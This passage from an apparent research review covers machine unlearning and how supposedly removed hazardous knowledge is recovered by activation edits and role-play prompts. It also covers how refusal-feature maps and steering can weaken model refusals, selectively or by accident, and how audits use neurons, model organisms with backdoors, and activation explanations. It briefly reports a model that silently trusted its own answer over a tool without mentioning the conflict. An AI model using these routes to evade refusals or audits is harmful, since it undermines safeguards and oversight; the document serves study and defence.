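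In the other group, the model seems to compute the answer partway through and then suppress it close to the output. According to the press account, four methods belong to this group, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a gentler related method.

Interventions supported this explanation. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some suppressed answers rank first again. If the researchers copied those neurons' activity from the original model, the copied activity might have contained part of the answers.

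Another experiment is less open to that objection. For two unlearning methods, the researchers removed a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions. The right answer then ranked first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. A single direction used for every question can hardly contain the answer to each one, so the unlearned models must still have held the answers.

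A companion post by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, helps explain why erasing a fact is hard. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of 18 facts, the number was between 44 and 273, according to the press account. The neurons also serve other facts. One of them in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so deleting it to remove knowledge of the tool could damage knowledge of the Gospel's author.

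Whether hidden knowledge comes back depends on the unlearning method as well as the test. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports an experiment that removed a direction linked to the unlearned material and measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. Accuracy rose substantially with the unlearning method RMU, and with NPO it recovered 64 per cent of the loss. Removing control directions caused no significant recovery, and general knowledge scores stayed flat. Two other unlearning methods showed no confirmed recovery.

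One of those two was gradient difference, the method that failed Deeb and Roger's relearning test. The models and settings may differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat one failed attempt to recover knowledge as proof that it was removed. In the same post, removing the refusal direction did not raise accuracy. Unlearned models can therefore hide knowledge without using the mechanism behind ordinary refusals, so an auditor who looks only at refusal features could miss it.

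### Recovering invented biographies with prompts

Attackers who can only prompt a model have also recovered supposedly forgotten facts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared six unlearning methods on the same model. The researchers also described the study in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026).

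The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter chat version of Llama on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. No other text describes these authors, so the model could have learned about them only from this training. The researchers then tried to remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them.

Two of the methods worked through the prompt and left the weights unchanged, while the other four, including RMU and NPO, changed the weights. The researchers asked each model plain questions and measured how closely its behaviour matched that of a model trained without the forgotten authors. The prompt-based methods' scores fell to nearly zero as the number of forgotten authors grew. Several weight-based methods scored above 0.91, which would normally count as a success.

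The researchers then attacked the four weight-based methods, using the 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget. Another language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play and multiple choice, and revised the ones that failed. A judge model scored how much of the reference answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Kind of test | Replies that leaked information |
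|---|---|
| Attack prompts, no unlearning | 87.5% |
| Attack prompts, after unlearning | 72.8% to 84.3% |
| Plain questions in seven other languages | 2.95% |

Unlearning therefore gave little protection against the attacks. The low figure for translated questions suggests that translation alone does not bring the facts back, and that a test that varied only the language would have missed the problem.

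The leak rates probably overstate how many complete facts the models revealed. A threshold of 0.2 can count a reply as a leak when it shares only part of the reference answer, and a multiple-choice prompt may already contain the right answer. Human checkers agreed with the automatic verdict on seven of ten replies. The judge's scores had a 0.924 correlation with a simple measure of shared wording, so the judge adds little independent evidence. A model not trained on the two authors would be a better baseline than the 87.5 per cent, because its leak rate would show how often guesses and borrowed wording are counted as recovered knowledge.

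### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

The best evidence that a model can lack hazardous knowledge comes from methods that act before or during pretraining. If developers filter the relevant documents out of the training data, the model does not learn the material in the first place. Researchers have filtered out material on biological threats for models of several billion parameters. These models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on the missing subject as models protected after training. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does not stop a model that can search the web from using what it finds there.

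*Selective gradient masking*, an account of research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes practical problems with filtering training data. Labelling billions of documents is expensive and error-prone, and useful texts such as chemistry books often contain hazardous material. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining just to fix an existing model.

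The Fellows' alternative is less sensitive to labelling mistakes. During pretraining, it confines what the model learns from text labelled as hazardous to a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. Restoring the deleted abilities took seven times as much retraining as after traditional unlearning. The method also preserved general abilities better than filtering for the same amount of removal, especially when the labels were imperfect.

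A factor of seven is a large improvement over traditional unlearning, but a small amount of retraining often reverses traditional unlearning, so the improvement doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. To decide that, one would compare how much training it takes to restore the knowledge with how much it takes to teach it to a model that never had it.

A developer can follow ordinary unlearning with distillation, which trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. In the earlier example, once $g$ is zero, the outputs are zero whatever the stored values are, so the new model cannot learn those values. In experiments with small language models, models distilled this way relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated.

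Distillation can only remove knowledge that is no longer present in the first model's outputs. The 14 models in the Anthropic study still gave the right answer text the highest probability on most of the relevant questions. A new model trained to copy such probabilities might learn the same knowledge, even if the first model never chose the right letter. Distillation also uses much of the computing power of a full pretraining run, far more than editing a finished model does.

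Some developers have a reason to prefer hiding hazardous knowledge to removing it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes research by AE Studio, gives the example of virology knowledge that can help people make a vaccine or a deadly pathogen. One goal of the research is to limit access to such knowledge while letting trusted users keep it. A model with such a switch still contains the knowledge, so its safety depends on who has access to the switch.

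### What would justify the word "removed"

Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers say whether a method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to reach. A claim of removal needs a comparison with a model that never learned the material but otherwise resembles the unlearned one. Testers should attack both in the same way and measure the largest difference in accuracy:

$$G=\max_{a}\left[A_{\mathrm{unlearned}}(a)-A_{\mathrm{never}}(a)\right]$$

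Here $A(a)$ is a model's accuracy on the forgotten material after attack $a$. If an attack raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 25 to 60 per cent and the comparison model's from 25 to 30, the 30-point difference is evidence of hidden knowledge. If both rise to 30, the attack has probably only helped the models guess.

Taking the largest difference matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adopts part of this idea by scoring each model on its highest accuracy across a varied set of jailbreaks. The more attacks testers try, the more likely one is to look successful by luck, so they should confirm the best attack on new questions.

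The attacks should include prompts, changes to activations and retraining on unrelated facts from the same subject. The retraining should be thorough, because when Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, a more extensive search still recovered about as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. The test should use facts the model learned in pretraining, because invented facts added later may be easier to erase.

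Testers also need to know that their measurements can distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that lacks it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework with 13 unlearning methods and 16 evaluations, includes a benchmark that checks whether the evaluations are faithful and robust. A measure that gives similar scores to the original model and to one trained without the material cannot support a claim that the knowledge was removed.

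A test with few questions can miss small amounts of remaining hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger measured each result on two sets of 157 questions, so the margin of error is up to about 5.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 9,600 questions, and even then a few dangerous facts could go unnoticed.

Skills are harder to test than facts. Nobody can divide the ability to write computer code into independent parts, so retraining a model on some of it may teach the model the rest. Testers could instead measure how much training the model needs to regain the skill, and how much a model that never had the skill needs to learn it. The word "removed" would fit only if the two amounts were about equal.

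## How the same features could be misused

If a model's weights still contain hazardous knowledge, its refusals may be the main thing keeping that knowledge from people who ask for it. A list of the features that refusal depends on helps someone who wants to suppress those features as much as it helps a developer who wants to protect them. How much harm the list could do depends on who has white-box access to the model and what they could already do without the list.

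### Who can change a model's features

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, from systems that only a company's own staff can use to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Everyone who downloads a model has white-box access to it. Users of a hosted model can only exchange text with the developer's servers, so they cannot change the model's features directly. Only the developer, people it gives white-box access and anyone who steals the weights can do that.

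The developer of a hosted model can also watch for misuse and undo mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because copies that people had already downloaded would have kept working.

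Only a few people need to know how to weaken an open-weight model, because one person can modify it and pass the copy on to many others (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A fix the developer publishes later protects only the people who choose to install it. But the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk from those models to come from well-resourced groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor a reason to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

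Some hosted services fall between the two extremes because they let customers fine-tune a model or steer its features. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers weakened safeguards through fine-tuning services. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in a similar hosted one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A list of SAE features would be of limited use for this because it applies to one model and one dictionary, though it might suggest what kinds of prompt to try.

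### How much risk a feature map adds

Researchers who publish work on refusal often argue that it adds little risk, because people with white-box access already have other ways to weaken a model. Arditi and colleagues made this argument about the refusal direction in 2024, when fine-tuning was already well known to remove the safeguards of open-weight models. They acknowledged that their method made removing them slightly easier, but did not think it substantially changed the risks of releasing weights.

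The argument is well supported in the case of someone who only wants a model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Feature ablation is also less effective than these cruder methods. The search by Prakash and colleagues failed on many prompts, even though it ran separately for each one.

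Prakash and colleagues also report that ablating features raises a model's loss slightly more than removing the refusal direction does, but their measurements vary by model. On a set of everyday instructions, ablating features left Llama with a higher loss than removing the direction did (2.17 versus 1.78), but left Gemma with a lower one (1.83 versus 1.93). On general documents, ablating features raised loss a little in Gemma and a lot in Llama. This loss of general performance makes feature ablation unattractive in Llama, though a better search for features might reduce it. *Breaking Bad*, a safety audit that used interpretability methods, found that models also differ widely in how much internal steering weakens their refusals, so a risk estimate for one model may not hold for another.

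The added risk could grow if developers block the cruder methods. Some training methods already make removing a model's refusal direction much less effective as a jailbreak. A map of the remaining routes to refusal would be more useful to an attacker against such a model. Its added usefulness would be limited, though, because the attacker could fine-tune the model instead, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

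Another weakness is that each new study can compare itself with everything published before it. If ten studies each make misuse 5 per cent easier than the last, together they make it about 63 per cent easier. A small increase in the chance of misuse also matters more when the model can do more damage. Arditi and colleagues thought that the risk from the models of 2024 might be fairly low, but warned that it could soon become significant as models improved.

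### Weakening refusal selectively

Fine-tuning a model or removing its refusal direction usually weakens refusal on all subjects, which a tester can detect with a few dozen harmful requests. A detailed feature map might allow someone to weaken refusal on one subject and leave it intact on the rest. An insider at a company that hosts a model could do this, as could someone who shares a modified copy of an open-weight model and presents it as safe.

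Ordinary tests could easily miss an edit that stops a model from refusing harmful requests on a single subject. Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests spread evenly over 20 subjects, and the original model refuses them all. If the edit ends every refusal on one of those subjects, the overall refusal rate falls only to 95 per cent. If the test does not cover the affected subject, the rate does not change.

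Tests of general ability may not reveal that a model's refusal has been suppressed. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how suppressing refusal by steering affects other behaviours. Nearly every other behaviour shifted, and models became more likely to flatter users. The one exception was performance on difficult science questions, so a tester who checked only for lost knowledge would have missed these changes.

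So far, the evidence that anyone could target refusals on a single subject is weak. Khindkar and Povarova weakened refusals of harmful requests while leaving refusals of questions about the model itself mostly intact, but those two kinds of request are very different. Yeo and colleagues found that features specific to one category of harm mattered less than features shared by all categories.

Prakash and colleagues tried to match Llama's refusal features to five categories of unsafe request by recording which categories activated each feature. Three people also labelled a sample of the features by reading their descriptions and the texts that activated them most. Their labels agreed with the activation-based ones only 13.4 per cent of the time. Agreement may have been low partly because activation is a loose criterion. Of 23 randomly chosen features that were active on at least one category,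 15 were active on all five. A feature that is active on a subject may therefore have nothing to do with refusing requests about it.

Someone who has the original weights can detect a modified copy by comparing the files, without running any behavioural tests. This does not work if the person running the model changes its activations instead, because the weights stay the same.

### Weakening refusal by accident

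Developers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they steer it for another purpose. This matters most for hosted models, where one change affects every user. An attacker can then exploit the weaker refusals through prompts alone.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two kinds of steering that a developer might want. One makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other makes it format answers as JSON, a standard layout for data. They learned the steering vectors from harmless examples, then gave three chat models 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The largest increases they highlight were these:

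| Purpose of steering | Model | Intended effect | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of harmless requests | Llama-3-8B | Refusals fell from 2% to 0% | Rose from 2% to 38.5% |
| Answers in JSON | Llama-2-7B | Valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% | Rose from 0% to 11.5% |

In the first case, steering removed 2 refusals from a set of 100 harmless requests and added about 146 harmful answers to the set of 400. A developer who measured only the intended effect would have recorded an improvement. The increase in harmful answers is not very surprising, because the vector came from the difference between refusing and complying and probably resembled the refusal direction. The JSON result is better evidence of an accident, since that vector had no obvious connection with safety.

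Steering with SAE features carries a similar risk. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B with each of 1,000 features on 100 harmful prompts that the model normally refused. On average, 4.6 per cent of the answers were harmful, while accuracy on general knowledge fell by less than 1 per cent at the same steering strength. In one example, a feature for Portuguese turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

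Random directions produced harmful answers at about the same rate, although the researchers applied them at a different layer. The cause may therefore be a general disturbance of the model's activations rather than the meaning of the features. That makes harmful answers hard to predict from feature labels. The feature that broke refusal most often, on 35 of the 100 prompts, was associated with modal verbs such as "can" and "should".

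Korznikov and colleagues also found that the effect of steering varied widely between kinds of harm. In Llama, it led to harmful answers on 13 per cent of trials about fraud and deception but only 0.1 per cent of those about sexual content. An accidental change can thus be selective too, and a short test can miss it if the effect is small. If steering breaks refusal on 5 per cent of harmful requests, a test with 20 randomly chosen requests has about a 36 per cent chance of finding no failures.

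Steering a model towards a personality trait can make it refuse more or less often. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 100 harmful prompts. With plain prompts, the share of harmful answers usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. When they added simple jailbreak text, some vectors raised the share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. At least one vector that reduced harmful answers also made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

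### Predicting which steering is unsafe

A developer could try to identify risky vectors in advance by comparing them with the refusal direction. In all but the smallest of Li and colleagues' six models, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks more successful, and the comparison explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors. However, the published statistics imply that there were only about nine vectors per model, which is few for such a precise figure.

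Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied a much larger set of behaviours and reached the opposite conclusion, that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict whether steering would increase refusal. They measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models, using about 128,000 answers per model. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a side effect.

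Both studies included a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement. Their measurements differed more, since Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful prompts, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal mainly on ordinary requests, with some borderline ones. There is good reason to suspect that a vector is unsafe if it points strongly against the refusal direction, but a nearly perpendicular vector may also be unsafe. The harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues found were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

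When Li and colleagues removed the part of a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction, the average change in harmful answers shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. The vector may affect other refusal directions, or later layers may restore the removed part.

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects better by estimating how a steering vector changes as it passes through later layers. For the side effects it ranked as largest, their method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. That is accurate enough to help choose what to test, but not to replace testing. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their safety tests, including automated jailbreaks, whenever they change a steering vector, its strength or where they apply it.

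### What researchers publish

Prakash and colleagues released their code and the index numbers of the features they found, which identify each feature in its SAE dictionary. They list the release among the paper's contributions and intend it to speed up safety and interpretability research. The paper has no section on misuse. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), by contrast, calls its method dual-use and recommends access controls and monitoring for any use outside research. A company can apply these measures to a model it hosts, but not to copies that other people download and run themselves.

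MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, took a more cautious approach in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems with known kinds of jailbreak prompt. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1 per cent on plain requests to 18.7 per cent with these prompts.

| Published | Available only to authorised reviewers |
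|---|---|
| Overall grade for each system | Exact attack prompts and reusable templates |
| Results by type of harm, averaged over systems | Each system's results by type of harm |
| Results by type of attack, averaged over systems | Code and detailed attack settings |
| Scoring rules and measured error rates | Judge models, their prompts and their thresholds |

Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. Because nobody can withdraw published results, Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. They also considered how much a release would reduce the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. This matters especially for open-weight models, because no developer can fix every copy.

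Some of the restrictions protect the benchmark's accuracy. Developers could train their models on published prompts and improve their scores without making the models safer. MLCommons also withheld each system's results by type of harm because it had only 24 original prompts per type and could not yet calculate a reliable margin of error.

The benchmark covers only prompt-based attacks, so its rules do not directly apply to lists of feature indices. By its test of effort and expertise, though, such a list looks more like an attack template than a summary of results, because someone who has it can skip a search that takes thousands of model runs.

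### The case for openness and the case for control

The scientific case for releasing indices is strong. Two teams that use different SAEs may get quite different lists, and they need the indices to tell whether the dictionaries or the search methods caused the difference. Open release also lets researchers without connections to a large organisation check the work, whereas controlled access depends on whom the organisation chooses to trust. Tse and colleagues note that some interpretability research requires direct access to a model's weights, and most published experiments on refusal features used open-weight models for this reason.

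Withholding the feature indices also achieves little if the code is public, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the search. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the release probably added little risk, because both models are small and anyone who downloads them can already weaken their refusals more effectively by other means.

The balance would be different for a list that let people selectively weaken a much more capable open-weight model. Researchers could then publish the search method in general terms, the number of features, the controls and the average effects, and give the indices and working code only to reviewers who need to reproduce the result. Xiong and colleagues argue that publicising accidental weakening is worthwhile because developers may be using affected models without knowing it. That is a good reason to report that a problem exists and how large it is, which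 rarely requires publishing the exact features.

Controlled access works only if independent reviewers use it. Maple and colleagues say verification should not rely on a developer's word alone. To verify a feature list, reviewers would need the model, the SAE dictionary and the feature indices so that they could repeat the ablations and compare them with random controls.

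## What a safety audit can learn from features

Reviewers who can repeat a developer's ablations can investigate more than the refusal rate, which measures how often a model declined but not what in the request made it decline. Feature measurements might show which kinds of harm trigger a refusal. They might also reveal thin coverage, such as a subject that activates few harm features.

Features could also help an auditor judge a fix for a jailbreak. Suppose a developer retrains a model until it refuses a role-play prompt that used to jailbreak it. The model may now detect the harmful request inside the role-play, or it may refuse anything that resembles the script. Either way, it would pass a test built from the old prompts. An auditor could check whether the harm features have become more active on the request, then put harmless requests into the same script and see whether the model refuses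 those too.

All of this depends on correct labels and on a dictionary that contains the relevant features.

### Matching features to kinds of harm

Prakash and colleagues hope that feature maps will let auditors ask how much refusal depends on legal reasoning or on moral rules of thumb. They made a first map for Llama from 2,586 unsafe requests in five categories: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy and copyright. They assigned each feature to every category whose requests activated it. Most features were assigned to dangerous or sensitive topics, often along with other categories.

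Human labels matched this map only 13.42 per cent of the time. A label counted if at least two of the three annotators chose it.

The map's rule is probably too generous. Each category holds about 500 requests on average, so a feature with a 1 per cent chance of activating on a request for reasons unrelated to harm would have a more than 99 per cent chance of activating at least once in 500 requests. The human labels may also be wrong, because the annotators relied on descriptions written from general text. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary would separate the concepts better. Whatever the cause, an auditor could not use this map to decide which kinds of harm Llama's refusals cover.

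### How Safe-SAIL chose its dictionary

A stricter rule compares each harmful query with a nearly identical harmless one. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, applied this idea to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They collected queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the sensitive concept and keep the rest of the wording. This gave them 10,000 pairs. For feature $k$ and $n$ pairs on one subject, they calculated

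$$\mathrm{freq}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{C,i}\,(1-Q_{D,i})$$

Here $Q_{C,i}$ is 1 if the feature is active on the original query in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $Q_{D,i}$ is defined the same way for the rewritten query. Suppose a feature is active on 60 of 100 violent queries and stays active on the rewrites of 20 of those. It scores 0.4, because in 40 of the 100 pairs it is active only on the violent version.

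Writing and checking an explanation for every feature of every candidate SAE would take too many resources. Weng and colleagues therefore counted the features that scored above 0.25 and used the count to predict which SAE would yield the most safety features. They then tested the prediction by explaining each SAE's features. The table covers five SAEs trained on the MLP output of the same middle layer, each with 20,480 features.

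| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Features scoring above 0.25 | Safety features found | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | – |

The quick count ranked the five SAEs in the same order as the full explanations did. Reconstruction error would have been a bad guide, since the SAE with the lowest error produced no safety features, while an SAE on the residual stream after the same layer, with 200 features active at once, produced 505.

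Because of these differences, one auditor could report 1,160 safety features and another none after examining the same place in the same model. Before concluding that a model barely represents some kind of harm, an auditor would have to try several dictionaries and then test the model's behaviour on that subject.

### How well the explanations predict activity

Weng and colleagues released explanations for 1,758 safety-related features. A language model wrote each explanation after reading passages that activated the feature to different degrees. The passages came from 200,000 texts, a quarter of which contained risky material, so the explanations should suit safety work better than labels based only on general documents.

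To check an explanation, they gave it to a language model with new text and asked the model to predict where the feature would be active. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Predicting activity at every token is slow, so they split each query into segments and asked only whether the feature would be active in each. This cut the cost by 55 per cent, and the scores still correlated highly with those from the token-by-token method.

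Explanations written by DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. A correlation of 0.33 means that the prediction accounts for about 11 per cent of the variance in a feature's activity, so a typical explanation contains some information about when the feature is active but misses most of the variation. Even a perfect score would show only that the label tracks the feature's activity, not that changing the feature would change whether the model refuses a request.

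### Whether two auditors would find the same features

Prakash and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random seeds shared 30 per cent of their features. If that figure held for refusal features, about 33 of the 110 critical features in Llama would have a counterpart in a second SAE, and a search of that SAE might miss some of them.

Two auditors can list features that barely overlap and still agree about the model. Suppose one auditor's dictionary has features along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the other's has features along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. No feature in the first pair matches one in the second, since the highest cosine similarity between them is 0.71. But both pairs span the same plane, so removing that plane from the activations has the same effect whichever pair an auditor starts from.

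Two auditors should compare the effects of their interventions as well as their lists of features. Each could ablate their own features on the same new requests and record which refusals end. They would need to allow for chance agreement. If each ablation independently ended a random 70 per cent of refusals, the two would agree on 58 per cent of them, with both ablations ending the refusal in 49 per cent of cases and neither ending it in 9 per cent.

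Language is another source of disagreement. Several features that Weng and colleagues explained respond specifically to sexual content in Chinese. An auditor who tested only English prompts would record them as inactive and might leave them out. A feature could also have different meanings in English and Chinese. An auditor could check for this by translating the paired queries and scoring each feature separately in each language.

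### The dispute over neurons

Using neurons instead of SAE features would remove the disagreement that comes from training a new dictionary, because neurons are part of the model and every auditor starts with the same list. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret, but in late 2026 several of them argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that much of the early evidence for superposition came from flawed network designs and weak tools. In an older image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. In language models, he estimates that about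 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Africa (2026), summarising the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, puts the share of neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures at only 2 to 4 per cent.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

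That test is fairly easy on random text, because a description such as "violence" would separate violent passages from recipes even if the neuron responded only to knives. The paired queries of Weng and colleagues would be a harder test, because the two queries in each pair differ in little except the concept. For a more demanding check, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with values simulated from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating it. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

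Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a similar view by examining both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can therefore respond to many inputs across a large body of text and still make one clear contribution each time.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire paper, pointed out that the paper's sparsity figures came from a single model. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many. The number matters more than the share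 in an audit, because an auditor has to read neurons one by one.

Rare behaviour can also change a lot when average loss rises only slightly. If one token in a thousand belonged to a refusal, an edit that doubled the loss on those tokens would raise the average loss by only about 0.1 per cent. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues deleted might therefore matter for refusal, and repeating their test on harmful requests would show whether they do.

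In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes a compromise in which models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is more necessary in the residual stream. If so, neurons might be good units for naming what a model computes, but the refusal direction would still overlap with other features because it lies in the residual stream.

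testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the Goodfire methods work on their unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably transfers. For now, the choice of neurons makes an audit easier to repeat, but it does not make a list of refusal neurons complete.

### Searching fine-tuned models for hidden behaviours

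Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety tasks. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } i = a_i(x)\,w_i$$

The activation $a_i(x)$ depends on the input $x$ but the vector $w_i$ does not, so each neuron works like a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts. A researcher can use $a_i$ to detect those contexts, or add $w_i$ by hand to steer the model.

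Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for a task without training anything or using labelled examples. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search over the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most and readouts of what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. An auditor who has labelled examples of a harm should normally use a trained classifier to detect it. Neurons are more useful when nobody has yet collected examples of the harm.

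Their audits compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. This comparison is simple because both models have the same neurons in the same places. With an SAE, an auditor must either apply the original model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model or train a second dictionary and match features between the two.

Tests of the method used model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known flaw so that they can check an auditor's answer. Some had backdoors, each set off by a trigger in the prompt. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Still others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to that trait.

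Shone and Dunlap found neurons behind the trained behaviours and developed ways to find such behaviours from the weights. They concluded that auditors can use neurons to find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Descriptions written for the original model may therefore remain useful after fine-tuning. The same comparison could test whether a repair to a model's refusals changed neurons that respond to harm or only those that respond to a particular jailbreak's format.

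The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original, so it requires both and cannot reveal a flaw they share.

### Turning activations into text

SAE features and neurons give an auditor a long list of parts to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool at Anthropic that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation $\hat h$. The researchers trained both to make $\hat h$ resemble $h$, and measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

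$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which may have introduced biases. The finished explanations often contain false details. For example, explanations of a rhyme about a rabbit included quotations that were not in the prompt. Statements were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens. But researchers can check these patterns only for claims about the prompt, not for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

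Editing an explanation provides some causal evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in an explanation to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two reconstructions. The model then ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time. Of the five claims, this supports relevance.

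### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations had mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

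In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this account. In both cases, the researchers used the NLA to form a hypothesis and a separate method to test it.

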